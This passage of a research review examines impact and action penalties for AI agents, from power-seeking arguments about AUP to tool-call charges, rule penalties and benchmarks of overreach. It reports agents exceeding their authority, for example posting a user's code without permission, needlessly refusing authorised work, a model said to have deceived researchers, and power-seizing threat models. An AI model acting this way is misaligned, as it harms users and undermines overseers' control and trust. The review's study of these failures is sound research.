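Shah offered this as a strong expectation, not a proof. Turner's best reply is that a penalty can ignore most of what people value and still prevent catastrophes. The argument, which Turner sets out in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, runs as follows:

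1. Most catastrophes are "objective", in that they reduce the ability to pursue almost any goal and not only human ones.
2. An agent with the wrong goal tends to cause such a catastrophe because taking power away from people helps it reach that goal.
3. An agent that gains nothing from acquiring power therefore has little reason to cause a catastrophe, even if its goal is wrong.

Turner considers a possible exception in which an event traumatises some people so badly that they can no longer get what they want, but leaves everyone else unaffected. Turner replies that the traumatised people would also be worse at surviving or at making red cubes, so they too have lost power in general.

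On this view, the penalty has to block only large gains in power, so an agent could run a factory or break a vase with little penalty. Whether a usable penalty weight λ exists depends on each plan's reward and how much it raises the agent's power. Suppose an ordinary plan earns a reward of 1 and raises the agent's power by 1 unit, while seizing control earns 4 and raises it by 10. The ordinary plan is better than doing nothing if λ is below 1, and better than seizing control if λ is above ⅓, so the designer can use any weight between ⅓ and 1. If seizing control earns 10 or more, no weight works, even though seizing control raises the agent's power ten times as much as the ordinary plan does.

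The reply also assumes that a designer can tell which plans bring more power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but adds that the claim may be of limited use for prediction because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. For example, one plan might bring more money and another more allies. AUP always ranks the options, but its ranking depends on which auxiliary goals the designer picked.

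Turner's other reply is that AUP learns something about human values indirectly. People switch off agents that upset them, and an agent that expects to be switched off loses most of its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, so AUP penalizes plans that people would dislike. In his comment, Shah wrote that this could backfire, because people may be slightly more likely to switch off an agent that does anything unfamiliar. If each unfamiliar action reduces the auxiliary values by 2%, then at λ = 0.67 fifty of them cancel about two thirds of a task reward of 1. Shah also argued that an agent guided by people's approval no longer ignores human values.

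Krakovna told AXRP that Shah was probably right about measures that ignore human values, but did not think designers had to leave those values out. They could give more weight to the states people care about, or describe the world in terms that matter to people. Krakovna tentatively suggested that a separate penalty is still useful even if a designer has to learn what people want anyway, because it makes the reward function easier to understand.

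Naiff and Goel argue that impact is easier to learn than values. People with opposite values can still agree that invading a country has a large impact. Where people disagree, the designer can use the highest estimate anyone gives, to be safe. But this makes the agent more likely to do nothing, because in a large enough population somebody will object to almost anything. Naiff and Goel accept that overestimating impact restricts the agent more than necessary.

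Shah's three conditions imply that penalised agents will be idle only if the designer insists on complete safety and refuses to use any information about human values. A measure that fails to meet the conditions may let the agent do harm instead. Turner's version gives up some safety, since it doesn't try to prevent every small harm, and it also stops well-meaning agents from doing anything that requires a lot of power.

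### What could replace the null action?

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a policy known to be safe and use it as the baseline. For a car, the policy might be to slow down and pull over. The experts would have to know a safe response to every situation the car might face, including a tunnel with no hard shoulder. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such a policy takes a lot of time and isn't always possible.

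Krakovna and colleagues propose "following the road" as a better default for the winding-road example. The baseline then no longer includes a crash, so spilling the coffee incurs the full penalty again. But the designer has to define "following the road" without reference to a particular destination, and a new task such as parking would need a new default.

The designer could also use normal behaviour as the baseline. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen. The designer could get such a policy by copying human drivers, but would then need records of how people behave in the situations the agent will meet, and good reason to think that this behaviour is acceptable. If drivers on a road usually speed, an agent that speeds there incurs no penalty. If the measure counts every difference, a car is penalised for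 braking earlier than people do, even though this is safer.

Other proposals keep the null action but change when or how the comparison uses it:

- *Restart the baseline after each reward.* Writing as Vika, Krakovna suggests imagining inaction from the last moment the agent earned a task reward. A rescued vase would become part of the baseline, while an open door would not until the shopping was done. The designer needs a reward that arrives only when the agent completes something, with no bonuses along the way.
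- *Use a causal graph.* Lindner and colleagues propose protecting the effects that follow from reaching the goal and letting the agent undo everything else. The designer needs a map of what causes what, and a task with a distinct goal state.
- *Let the agent keep acting in the rollout.* With an inaction rollout, a robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing, so every jump seems to end in a fall. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting the future under the agent's current policy instead. The designer needs a policy that can already land, and the penalty will change as the policy improves.

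An agent might satisfy any of these measures while its effects come about through other systems.

Replacing the null action with another default doesn't remove the break-even calculation. The agent still avoids the penalty by following the default, so if the penalty's weight is too high, the agent never departs from it. In that case, a car whose default is the null action lets go of the wheel and crashes, while a car whose default is to follow the road misses its exit. Neither car reaches its destination, but the second keeps its passengers safe, and the designer has time to notice the mistake and lower the weight.

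## What happens when language-model agents are charged for using tools?

Designers who want a language-model agent to save effort usually apply an action penalty to each use of a tool, such as a search engine. The null action is to answer without using a tool. This is only partial inaction, because the model still produces an answer, though that answer may be a guess.

### Why agents call tools too often

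A language model calls a tool by writing a request, such as a search query or a few lines of Python, in a fixed format. Software outside the model runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model can then make another call or give its final answer. Each call takes time and may cost money. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result also stays in the text, so the model has to process it again on every later turn.

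If training rewards only correct answers, an agent loses no reward by making an unnecessary tool call, and the call occasionally helps. Ye and colleagues had a judge model review 221 attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of long research tasks, and it marked 68% of the tool calls as removable. Agents also overuse tools on easy tasks. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 750 tasks that most models can solve unaided to Llama-3.3-70B, which made 1,482 tool calls.

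Some charge is therefore reasonable. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scores Are Not Decisions* that adding one more tool beats stopping only if the expected gain in task value per unit of tool cost is at least the penalty weight λ. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a search raises its probability from 50% to 75%, the search is worthwhile at any charge up to 0.25.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

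Many designers use *group-relative training* for these agents. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and the designer subtracts a flat charge of 0.1 per call:

| Attempt | Calls | Correct? | Advantage, no charge | Reward, flat charge | Advantage, flat charge |
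|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | +0.5 | 0.9 | +0.55 |
| B | 3 | Yes | +0.5 | 0.7 | +0.35 |
| C | 0 | No | −0.5 | 0 | −0.35 |
| D | 2 | No | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.55 |

The charge makes training favour A over B, as the designer wanted. It also makes training discourage D more than C, although in D the model at least looked for the answer. If all four attempts had been wrong, only the charge would have distinguished them, and training would have favoured the attempt with no calls. A model that can't yet use its tools well will produce many such groups on hard questions.

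Lowering the charge may not help, because many versions of the method also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of four wrong attempts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 tool calls, the attempt with no calls then gets an advantage of 1.34 whether the charge is 0.1 or 0.001.

### Rewarding correct answers that use fewer calls

*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OTC, which multiplies the reward for correctness by an efficiency factor, so a wrong answer earns 0 however few tool calls the model made. When the researchers instead added an efficiency reward to the correctness reward, the model earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

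In the group-relative version, let m be the number of calls in an attempt and n the fewest calls that any correct attempt at that question has needed. If n is above zero, the efficiency factor is

sin(πm / (m + n)).

The factor equals 1 when m = n. In the example above, n is 1, so A earns 1 and B, which made three calls, earns 0.71. C and D earn 0. If some attempt has succeeded without any calls, n is 0 and the factor becomes cos(πm / (2m + c)), where c is the maximum number of calls. With c = 4, one call reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.87 and four calls reduce it to 0.5.

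Wang and colleagues compared OTC with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only correctness. On a set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model made 3.28 searches per question with Search-R1 and 1.04 with OTC, while its accuracy was almost the same (44.9% and 44.6%). With a 3-billion-parameter model, OTC was less accurate than Search-R1 under one training algorithm (35.5% versus 40.3%) but more accurate under group-relative training (44.4% versus 40.4%).

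Most of the searches that OTC removed from the larger model were evidently unnecessary. But all these models still searched about once per question, so the results don't show what happens when a penalty discourages a model from making the one search it needs. Wang and colleagues also argue that minimising tool calls maximises a model's internal reasoning, but more reasoning can't help when the model lacks the information it needs.

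### A translator that the model needed

Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Translate-R1*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that already reasons well in English, on tasks in 22 languages and two invented ones. The tasks included mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and writing that had to follow a set of instructions. The model could answer directly or make up to two calls to a much larger model for translation.

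They compared an untrained model with models trained under four reward schemes: no charge, a flat charge of 0.1 per call, OTC, and their own *gated* charge, which applies only when the model often succeeds unaided. "Low-resource" languages, such as Hausa and Quechua, have relatively few digital speakers, and "high-resource" ones include English and French:

| | Untrained | No charge | Flat charge | OTC | Gated charge |
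|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, low-resource: score | 49.3 | 76.0 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 74.5 |
| Tool use | 1.4% | 66.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics, low-resource: score | 30.1 | 62.8 | 51.5 | 42.2 | 61.2 |
| Tool use | 7.3% | 92.7% | 27.8% | 22.8% | 55.6% |
| Multiple choice, high-resource: score | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| Tool use | 0% | 77.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 19.7% |

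With no charge, the model learned to translate nearly everything, including questions in high-resource languages, where translation gained nothing. The flat charge and OTC stopped this unnecessary translation, but they changed the model little on low-resource multiple-choice questions. The untrained model hardly ever called the translator, so the charges kept it from learning to use a helpful tool. A separate model that Jayarao and colleagues trained without a translator scored 54.0 on these questions.

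The flat charge failed only partly in mathematics, where the model still improved by 21 points. Inaction was justified when the task was to follow writing instructions in a low-resource language. All versions almost never used the translator, and all the trained ones scored about 60.

The failure on multiple-choice questions looks like inaction from failed learning, because a much better policy was available under the reward as written. The gated model used tools on 47.5% of questions and could make at most two calls on each, so it averaged at most 0.95 calls per question. Under the flat charge, those calls would have reduced its net reward by at most 0.095 per question, to about 0.65. The model trained under that charge earned about 0.49.

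Jayarao and colleagues also varied the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.3, and tool use fell to the same low level each time. At 0.3, the penalty for the gated model's calls could reach 0.285 per question, slightly more than the calls gain, so not using the translator might be optimal at that weight, though it clearly isn't at 0.05.

The pattern held on multiple-choice questions in six low-resource languages that the model had not trained on. The flat charge scored 44.7, OTC 47.0 and the gated charge 73.7. The researchers chose a translator about thirty times the size of the model calling it so that poor translations wouldn't obscure the results. With a weaker translator, refusing to translate would lower scores less.

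### How correct guesses discourage a needed tool

Jayarao and colleagues attribute the failure to a feedback loop:

1. The model answers a question it doesn't properly understand, without translating it, and happens to be right.
2. The charge gives this answer a higher reward than the correct answers that used the translator.
3. Training makes translation less common, so later groups contain more unaided attempts, and some of those are right by chance too.
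4. Eventually the model translates so rarely that it gets little evidence of how much translation helps.

OTC doesn't prevent this, even though it gives no reward for wrong answers. One lucky guess without the translator sets n to 0, and every correct answer that used the translator then gets a smaller reward.

An example may explain why the size of the charge mattered so little. Suppose seven of eight attempts translate the question once and answer correctly, while the eighth answers unaided. After division by the standard deviation, the eighth attempt's advantage is +2.65 if its answer is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, for any positive charge below 1. The untrained model was right about half the time on these questions, so the two outcomes nearly cancel and training barely favours translating. Without a charge, the eighth attempt's advantage would be 0 if it were right and still −2.65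 if it were wrong, so training would favour translating.

This loop differs from the early loss of exploration in control tasks, where the agent has not yet found any reward. Here the null action earns a reward about half the time, which makes it harder for the agent to learn that acting would be better.

### Charging only when the model can manage alone

The gated charge interrupts the loop at the second step. For each correct attempt, the reward becomes

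r′ = r − λw if at least K attempts in the group were correct without the tool and at least one was correct with it,

r′ = r otherwise.

Here w is the attempt's tool cost minus the average tool cost of the group's correct attempts, so attempts that use fewer calls than average get a small bonus. Jayarao and colleagues used groups of eight and set K to 6.

Suppose the model makes seven attempts without help and one in which it translates and answers correctly. If it has an 82% chance of answering correctly without help, the charge applies in 63% of such groups. If that chance is 50%, the charge applies in 6% of them, and if it is 25%, in about one in 750. The designer doesn't have to specify which languages are hard. A lower threshold gives less protection. At the same point in training, tool use in low-resource mathematics was 38% with K = 4 and 58% with K = 6.

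The gate does not penalize all unnecessary translator use. The charge applies only when at least six of the eight attempts succeed without the translator, so it never applies to a group in which three or more attempts use it. A model that already translates most French questions, for example, would continue to do so without penalty. This may be why the gated model still used the translator on questions in high-resource languages.

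Jayarao and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the gate again kept most of the benefit of uncharged translation. They ran only the uncharged and gated versions at that size, so the results don't show whether the larger model would also have failed to adopt the translator under a flat charge.

### Charging less on hard questions

*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EAPO, a method that gradually reduces the penalty for using tools as questions get harder. EAPO has the model attempt each question 16 times and blocks the tools in at least two of those attempts. The blocked attempts give direct evidence of whether the model could have answered without tools, which ordinary training rarely provides once a model relies on them.

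EAPO defines a question's difficulty d as the share of the 16 attempts that fail. It then multiplies each attempt's reward by

d + (1 − d)·exp(−β(m − n)),

where m is the attempt's number of calls, n is the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question, and β, normally 1, sets the strength of the charge. Tool-free attempts keep their full reward. Consider a correct attempt that uses two more calls than necessary. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, it keeps only 24% of its reward. If just two succeed, it keeps 89%. The charge is therefore weak early in training, when most attempts fail, and grows as the model improves, much like a penalty curriculum for a walking robot.

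Chen and colleagues trained three models to use a search engine and a Python interpreter. They compared EAPO with GRPO, a standard form of group-relative training, on five sets of mathematics problems and four sets of questions that require factual research:

| Model | Method | Mathematics: accuracy | Calls | Research: score | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 51.7 | 1.13 | 36.3 | 2.54 |
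| | EAPO | 55.0 | 0.97 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 60.2 | 0.96 | 46.8 | 2.87 |
| | EAPO | 63.5 | 0.99 | 51.6 | 2.08 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GRPO | 49.3 | 1.11 | 48.7 | 3.04 |
| | EAPO | 55.1 | 0.99 | 52.2 | 2.11 |

Averaged over all nine sets, scores rose by four to five points while tool calls fell by 18% to 25%. Most of the drop in calls came from the research questions. The models kept using tools, and the penalty evidently did not reduce useful calls.

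It is less clear that the adjustment for difficulty made the difference. Chen and colleagues argue that uniform charges, such as OTC's, suppress useful calls, but they didn't test OTC or any other uniform charge. When they removed the charge altogether, calls on one set of research questions rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and the score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. This shows that the charge helped, but a flat charge might have helped as much. EAPO also gives extra weight to words the model was unsure of when it answered correctly, and removing this lowered the scores by a similar amount.

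*AdaTIR* (2026) compares a difficulty-aware charge with OTC on mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solves with the help of code. It reports a 14.2% drop in accuracy for OTC and a gain of 6.6 percentage points for its own method. The drop matches a fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in Wang and colleagues' results on a 30-problem competition, a difference of only one problem, and the gain amounts to only two problems. The OTC figures also come from a setting that allowed three calls per problem, while *AdaTIR* allowed one. Translate-R1 provides far stronger evidence against uniform charges, because its low-resource multiple-choice score is based on 600 questions and the gap is about 25 points.

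Designers can also use another model to select which calls to penalise. The reward in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) subtracts a penalty only for calls that a judge model classifies as unnecessary for answering the question. A call that the agent needs therefore incurs no penalty unless the judge misclassifies it.

### A larger model that drifted towards no calls

Larger models are also at risk. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on long research tasks with a conventional efficiency reward, and partway through training it drifted towards making no tool calls. Once every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. If none of the attempts searches, the group also contains no evidence that searching would have helped.

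Their own method changes the reward in two ways. First, it estimates how many calls each task needs and bases the penalty on the share of that budget used, so one call counts as a third of the budget on a three-call task but a tenth on a ten-call task. Second, it adds a penalty for each piece of required evidence the agent never obtained. An agent that guesses correctly without searching is treated as if it had used the whole budget, so it earns less than one that finds all the evidence with half the budget.

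Ye and colleagues also add a successful example, prepared in advance, to every group, so that each group includes at least one attempt that used tools. With these changes, models of three sizes kept calling tools throughout training. On four other sets of questions, the 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls but still lost some accuracy.

A fall in tool use is not enough to diagnose this problem. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that could use visual tools to examine images went from using them on about 20% of spatial-reasoning questions to about 2% under standard group-relative training, while its accuracy rose steadily. The designer has to check whether the model can still answer the questions for which it stopped using the tool.

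### Asking for fewer calls in the prompt

A designer can discourage tool use without any training by mentioning the cost in the model's instructions. Sun and colleagues tested this on six models, using tasks of controlled difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented place that the model can only look up. The table shows the average change from a neutral prompt:

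| Instruction | Easy tasks: calls per task | Accuracy (points) | Hard tasks: calls per task | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools only if necessary | −0.09 | −0.3 | −0.04 | −1.9 |
| Tools are expensive, use sparingly | −0.55 | −6.3 | −0.35 | −11.1 |
| Do not use any tools | −0.72 | −18.1 | −0.69 | −41.4 |

Asking the models to use tools sparingly reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones, and accuracy fell nearly three times as much per call saved on hard tasks as on easy ones. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, however, made fewer calls at every difficulty with almost no loss of accuracy.

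The models seem to have the information they need to make better decisions about when to use tools. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity before it began to answer, and the classifier predicted quite reliably whether the model would need a tool. They then used the prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question." This saved 0.66 tool calls on easy tasks and 0.24 on hard ones, and lowered accuracy by only about one point on each.

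Stating a penalty in the prompt can also have too little effect, even though the same kind of penalty in the training reward can make an agent too passive. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant, and told them that each call cost 0.05 and a correct answer was worth 1. The smaller models correctly judged the results to be useless but still searched until their last permitted action before answering.

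### Penalties on reasoning length

Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so designers sometimes penalise a model for the length of its reasoning. The model may then answer before it has reasoned enough, just as a model penalised for using tools may not use one it needs. In a review of earlier work, Chen and colleagues report that uniform length penalties often harm performance on harder problems, which need longer chains of reasoning.

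*MetaCtrl* (2026) trains a small controller to manage how long another model reasons. It rewards brevity only among correct attempts, to keep the controller from cutting off reasoning before the model has found the answer. This rule is a precaution and doesn't show how often length penalties cause too little reasoning. It also has the same weakness as OTC, because a correct guess after hardly any reasoning still scores higher than a longer, careful attempt.

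## Does penalising forbidden actions make language-model agents passive?

An agent can avoid a penalty that applies only to forbidden actions and still do its job, so this kind of penalty should cause much less inaction than one on every tool call.

Penalising forbidden actions can discourage action in general, because an agent in training hasn't yet learned which actions are forbidden. Suppose its actions break a rule with probability p, and each violation incurs a penalty of λ. Each action then loses pλ in reward on average, the same as if every action carried a penalty of pλ. The agent can reduce this loss by learning which actions to avoid, which lowers p, or by acting less. If forbidden actions are easy to recognise, p can fall almost to zero without any loss of useful work. Otherwise, the rule penalty continues to act like a penalty on every action.

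Li and Shi, who named the inaction trap, tested rule penalties in both kinds of setting. Li works at Pine AI, which makes an assistant that phones companies on people's behalf, and Shi is at the University of Washington.

### A reward for the result and a signal for each action

The method has two reward channels. The outcome channel gives a reward at the end of the attempt if the task succeeded. The path channel applies a penalty for each rule violation and adds a credit β when the agent does something the rules require, such as checking a precondition before making a change.

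They use group-relative training, so the model learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail. The rules impose a penalty of 1 for deleting files or editing the tests, and give a credit of 1 for running the tests:

| Attempt | Advantage from the outcome | Advantage from the penalty alone | Advantage from penalty and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
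| Runs the tests, edits the code, deletes a folder | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Runs the tests, edits the code | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Edits the tests | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Gives up at once | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

(The table adds up the signals for each attempt, whereas the real method attaches them to the actions responsible.)

All four attempts earned the same reward, so the outcome channel does not favour any of them. With the penalty alone, training favours giving up and an honest attempt equally, and giving up is usually easier to learn. Adding the credit makes training favour the honest attempt.

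Li and Shi describe this in terms of variance. If O is the outcome reward and Φ is the path signal with weight β, the variance of the total reward within a group is

Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ).

When every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so only the middle term remains. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, but the penalty is much less dangerous then, because an agent that had stopped working would not have succeeded. The penalty can only favour successes with fewer penalised actions.

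### A penalty on mistakes in mathematical proofs

The clearest case of collapse comes from theorem proving. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove competition-style theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. They tried five training signals, with three random seeds for each:

| Training signal | Seeds that kept proving theorems |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | 3 of 3 |
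| Credit for progress towards the goal | 3 of 3 |
| Credit for progress, paid only if the proof eventually succeeds | 3 of 3 |
| Penalty for invalid steps, plus credit | 1 of 3 |
| Penalty for invalid steps alone | 0 of 3 |

A model often can't know whether Lean will accept a step until it tries it, so p stays high. If 30% of steps fail and λ = 1, a ten-step attempt brings an average total penalty of 3, while making no attempt brings none.

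When the model receives only the penalty, the inaction comes from a badly specified reward. Even a flawless proof earns 0, the same as no proof, so the model has no incentive to write one. When the model receives both penalty and credit, the collapse of two seeds looks more like failed learning, because the third seed reached perfect success under the same reward, so a much better policy was available.

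However, Li and Shi report how often the model succeeded, not how often it tried, and a model can stop succeeding for reasons other than passivity. In a separate experiment on similar theorems, a 30-billion-parameter model rewarded only for finished proofs, with no penalty, broke down on three of five seeds because the training algorithm became unstable. Instability may therefore partly explain the two mixed results. The penalty-only result is more convincing because all three seeds failed in the way one would expect from the reward.

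### An airline agent that stopped making changes

Li and Shi also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated airline customer service, where the agent has to follow the airline's policy and make the change the customer wants. They compared three kinds of rule.

*Generic rules* covered good habits that apply to many tasks, such as confirming before a risky call. The agent could comply perfectly by never making risky calls, and it stopped making them within a handful of training rounds. The full method includes an outcome reward, so this result suggests that one doesn't always prevent an agent from becoming passive.

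*Procedural rules* came from the airline's own process. For example, the agent had to look up a reservation before changing it. These rules didn't cause a collapse. The agent needs the reservation details to make a correct change, so giving it credit for looking them up encourages it to do the task.

*Rules about content* forbade changes that the airline doesn't allow, such as modifying a basic-economy booking or charging a card that isn't in the customer's profile. These didn't cause a collapse either, but the agent learned more slowly than one trained on outcomes alone. Over 20 rounds, its average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35, while the other agent's rose from 0.09 to 0.50.

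Li and Shi phased out the procedural and content rules early in training but may not have done the same for the generic ones. Some of the difference between the two sets of rules may therefore come from the timing of the penalties, which also mattered for walking robots.

None of the rules did better on average than training on outcomes alone. They can exclude changes that are never allowed, but they don't specify which of the permitted changes a particular customer wants.

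### A terminal agent that did more work

In other tests, the penalties reduced violations without making agents passive. On small administration and customer-service tasks that Li and Shi wrote, agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full method broke almost no rules and took about as many actions.

A more realistic test used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real commands on an isolated computer. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five seeds for each version:

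| | Outcome reward only | With the rule penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The agent trained only on outcomes broke a rule almost once for every productive action, while the penalised agent broke one about once for every twenty productive actions. The difference in task success between the two agents was smaller than the variation between seeds.

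This is good evidence that the penalised agent wasn't idle, but much weaker evidence that it was useful. The nine extra productive actions per episode didn't raise its success rate, and a penalty can't lower that rate much when the model already fails about nine tasks in ten. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test a model that can do the tasks well.

The credit may also explain part of the increase in activity. In a related experiment on software repair, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on outcomes made about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout. With penalties and credits, that rose to 6.5 on one seed and 11.4 on the other, although neither version fixed any bugs. Li and Shi point out that the credit directly rewarded running tests and making edits, which accounts for part of this rise. The same may be true of the terminal agent if its credits covered the commands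 they counted as productive. The fall in violations is harder to attribute to the credits, since they did not reward the agent for avoiding violations.

### Four rules for designing a penalty

Li and Shi draw four rules from these experiments, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

**Penalising specific actions is safer than penalising a lack of progress**, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps. This advice rests mainly on reasoning, and a later experiment shows that it has exceptions. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a task reward with a penalty for any step after which the agent sees something it has already seen in that episode. It reports higher success rates and fewer repeated or invalid actions in simulated household and shopping tasks. The penalty probably doesn't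 make the agent passive because an agent that has to take a step on every turn and does nothing useful sees the same thing again and loses reward. If it could end the episode early, Li and Shi's warning would apply again.

The theorem-proving test supports continuing to reward the outcome, since the model stopped succeeding whenever it received only penalties. But credit for any valid step also kept the model working when there was no penalty. The agent may need some reward for acting, though not necessarily for the final result.

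Crediting the right action as well as penalising the wrong one helps, but it doesn't always work. When Li and Shi removed the credit in their own set of tasks, learning became slower and less stable. In theorem proving, though, adding credit to the penalty rescued only one of three seeds.

Training should ensure that the agent can discover the right action, and should check that action with a rule the agent can't game. In one of two experiments that support this, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, so it never earned credit for doing so, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. A single demonstration was enough for the agent to succeed on every new example.

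In the other experiment, Li and Shi used a copy of the model, instead of the fixed rules, to judge whether an action was a violation. The judge caught every real violation but had a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Training with the fixed rules left 0.38 violations per episode and an average success rate of 33%, while training with the judge left 0.94 violations and no successes. The 33% is weaker evidence than it appears, because its average and spread are what would result if one seed out of three succeeded fully and the other two failed.

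### How often do current agents overreach?

Developers rarely publish the penalties they use in training, so outsiders can't compare current agents trained with and without them. Researchers can still measure whether the agents do too much or too little.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there without permission. Every task could be completed safely, and the test software did not block the unauthorised action.

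The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its reasoning effort and the software around it, though more reasoning made almost no difference overall. In only about 6% of runs did the agent stay within its authority but leave the task unfinished. Many of those runs came from one model that kept exploring until it ran out of steps, so passivity was even less common.

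These figures come from tasks that Zhang and colleagues designed to tempt agents, starting from 44 documented cases of overreach. They don't measure how often agents overreach in everyday use, or whether an agent would refuse a permitted action that looked suspicious.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after adjustment for model and task type, though asking may simply be a sign of a careful run. A designer who penalises questions to save the user's time might remove a useful safeguard.

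### Agents that make both mistakes

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) measures overreach and needless refusal together. It gives an agent the same office request in two versions of a simulated company. The company's records show that the request is authorised in one version, for example because someone has verified a new payee, and unauthorised in the other. An agent therefore can't pass both versions by always refusing or always complying.

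These are results for six of the eleven models on the 100 hardest tasks:

| Model | Unauthorised reading or action | Authorised work completed | Authorised work refused or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.2% | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7.7% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 10.5% | 54.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 34.3% | 91.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.5% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
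| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 61.9% | 63.1% | 32.2% |

The GPT-6.2 models erred mostly towards caution and Gemini 4 Neon towards overreach. In all of its violations, Neon read protected records too early but then declined to carry out the forbidden action. Claude Opus 5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro often made both kinds of mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra made fewer of both than GPT-6 Astra, so a developer can reduce overreach without making an agent more passive.

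Much of the needless refusal came from too little investigation. In 58% of its failures on authorised requests, GPT-6.2 Astra never looked at the record that would have settled the question. The language models that answered without calling a translator they needed failed in a similar way, except that they guessed instead of declining.

The refusal rates are high partly because Zhao and Lin chose these tasks based on earlier model failures. They also wrote a separate set of 24 tasks, which they fixed before running any model. Needless refusal almost disappeared on that set, with four models completing between 94% and 100% of the authorised work. However, the models still read protected records in 7% to 33% of the cases where they had no authority to do so.

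A short checklist corrected most of this overreach. It named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, without saying whether they held. On the 12 tasks with protected records, the share of paired cases that the models handled correctly rose from 31–86% to 97–100%. A pair counts as correct only if the agent also completes the authorised version, so the agents didn't improve simply by refusing. In these tasks at least, the models could follow the rules when given a list of what to check.

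### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a large commercial model, which OpenAI says is trained with penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions. In simulated workplace tasks designed to be difficult, GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests.

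Penalties don't appear to have made this agent passive, but OpenAI also changed many other parts of the training, so the penalties' effect is unknown. The refusal test also focused on sensitive or easily misread topics. A model can readily answer questions on these topics and still decline a permitted payment. GPT-6 Astra refused or deferred nearly half of the authorised requests in Zhao and Lin's harder set.

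Overreach can still be serious enough to stop a release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dropped the model after it tried, in internal tests, to deceive researchers and exceed its assigned tasks.

Anthropic's reports show that greater caution sometimes comes with more needless refusals. On cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests about as often as other recent Claude models while still helping with legitimate security work.

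### Caution without an action penalty

A model can also learn to prefer inaction from the training that turns it into a chatbot. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change their advice. The researchers compared versions of a model with and without chatbot training and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

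The tests used older models that were giving advice, not agents carrying out tasks, so the size of the effect in current agents is unknown. But the result gives designers another explanation to check when an agent declines permitted work. If the agent was already declining such work before they added a rule penalty, lowering λ is unlikely to solve the problem.

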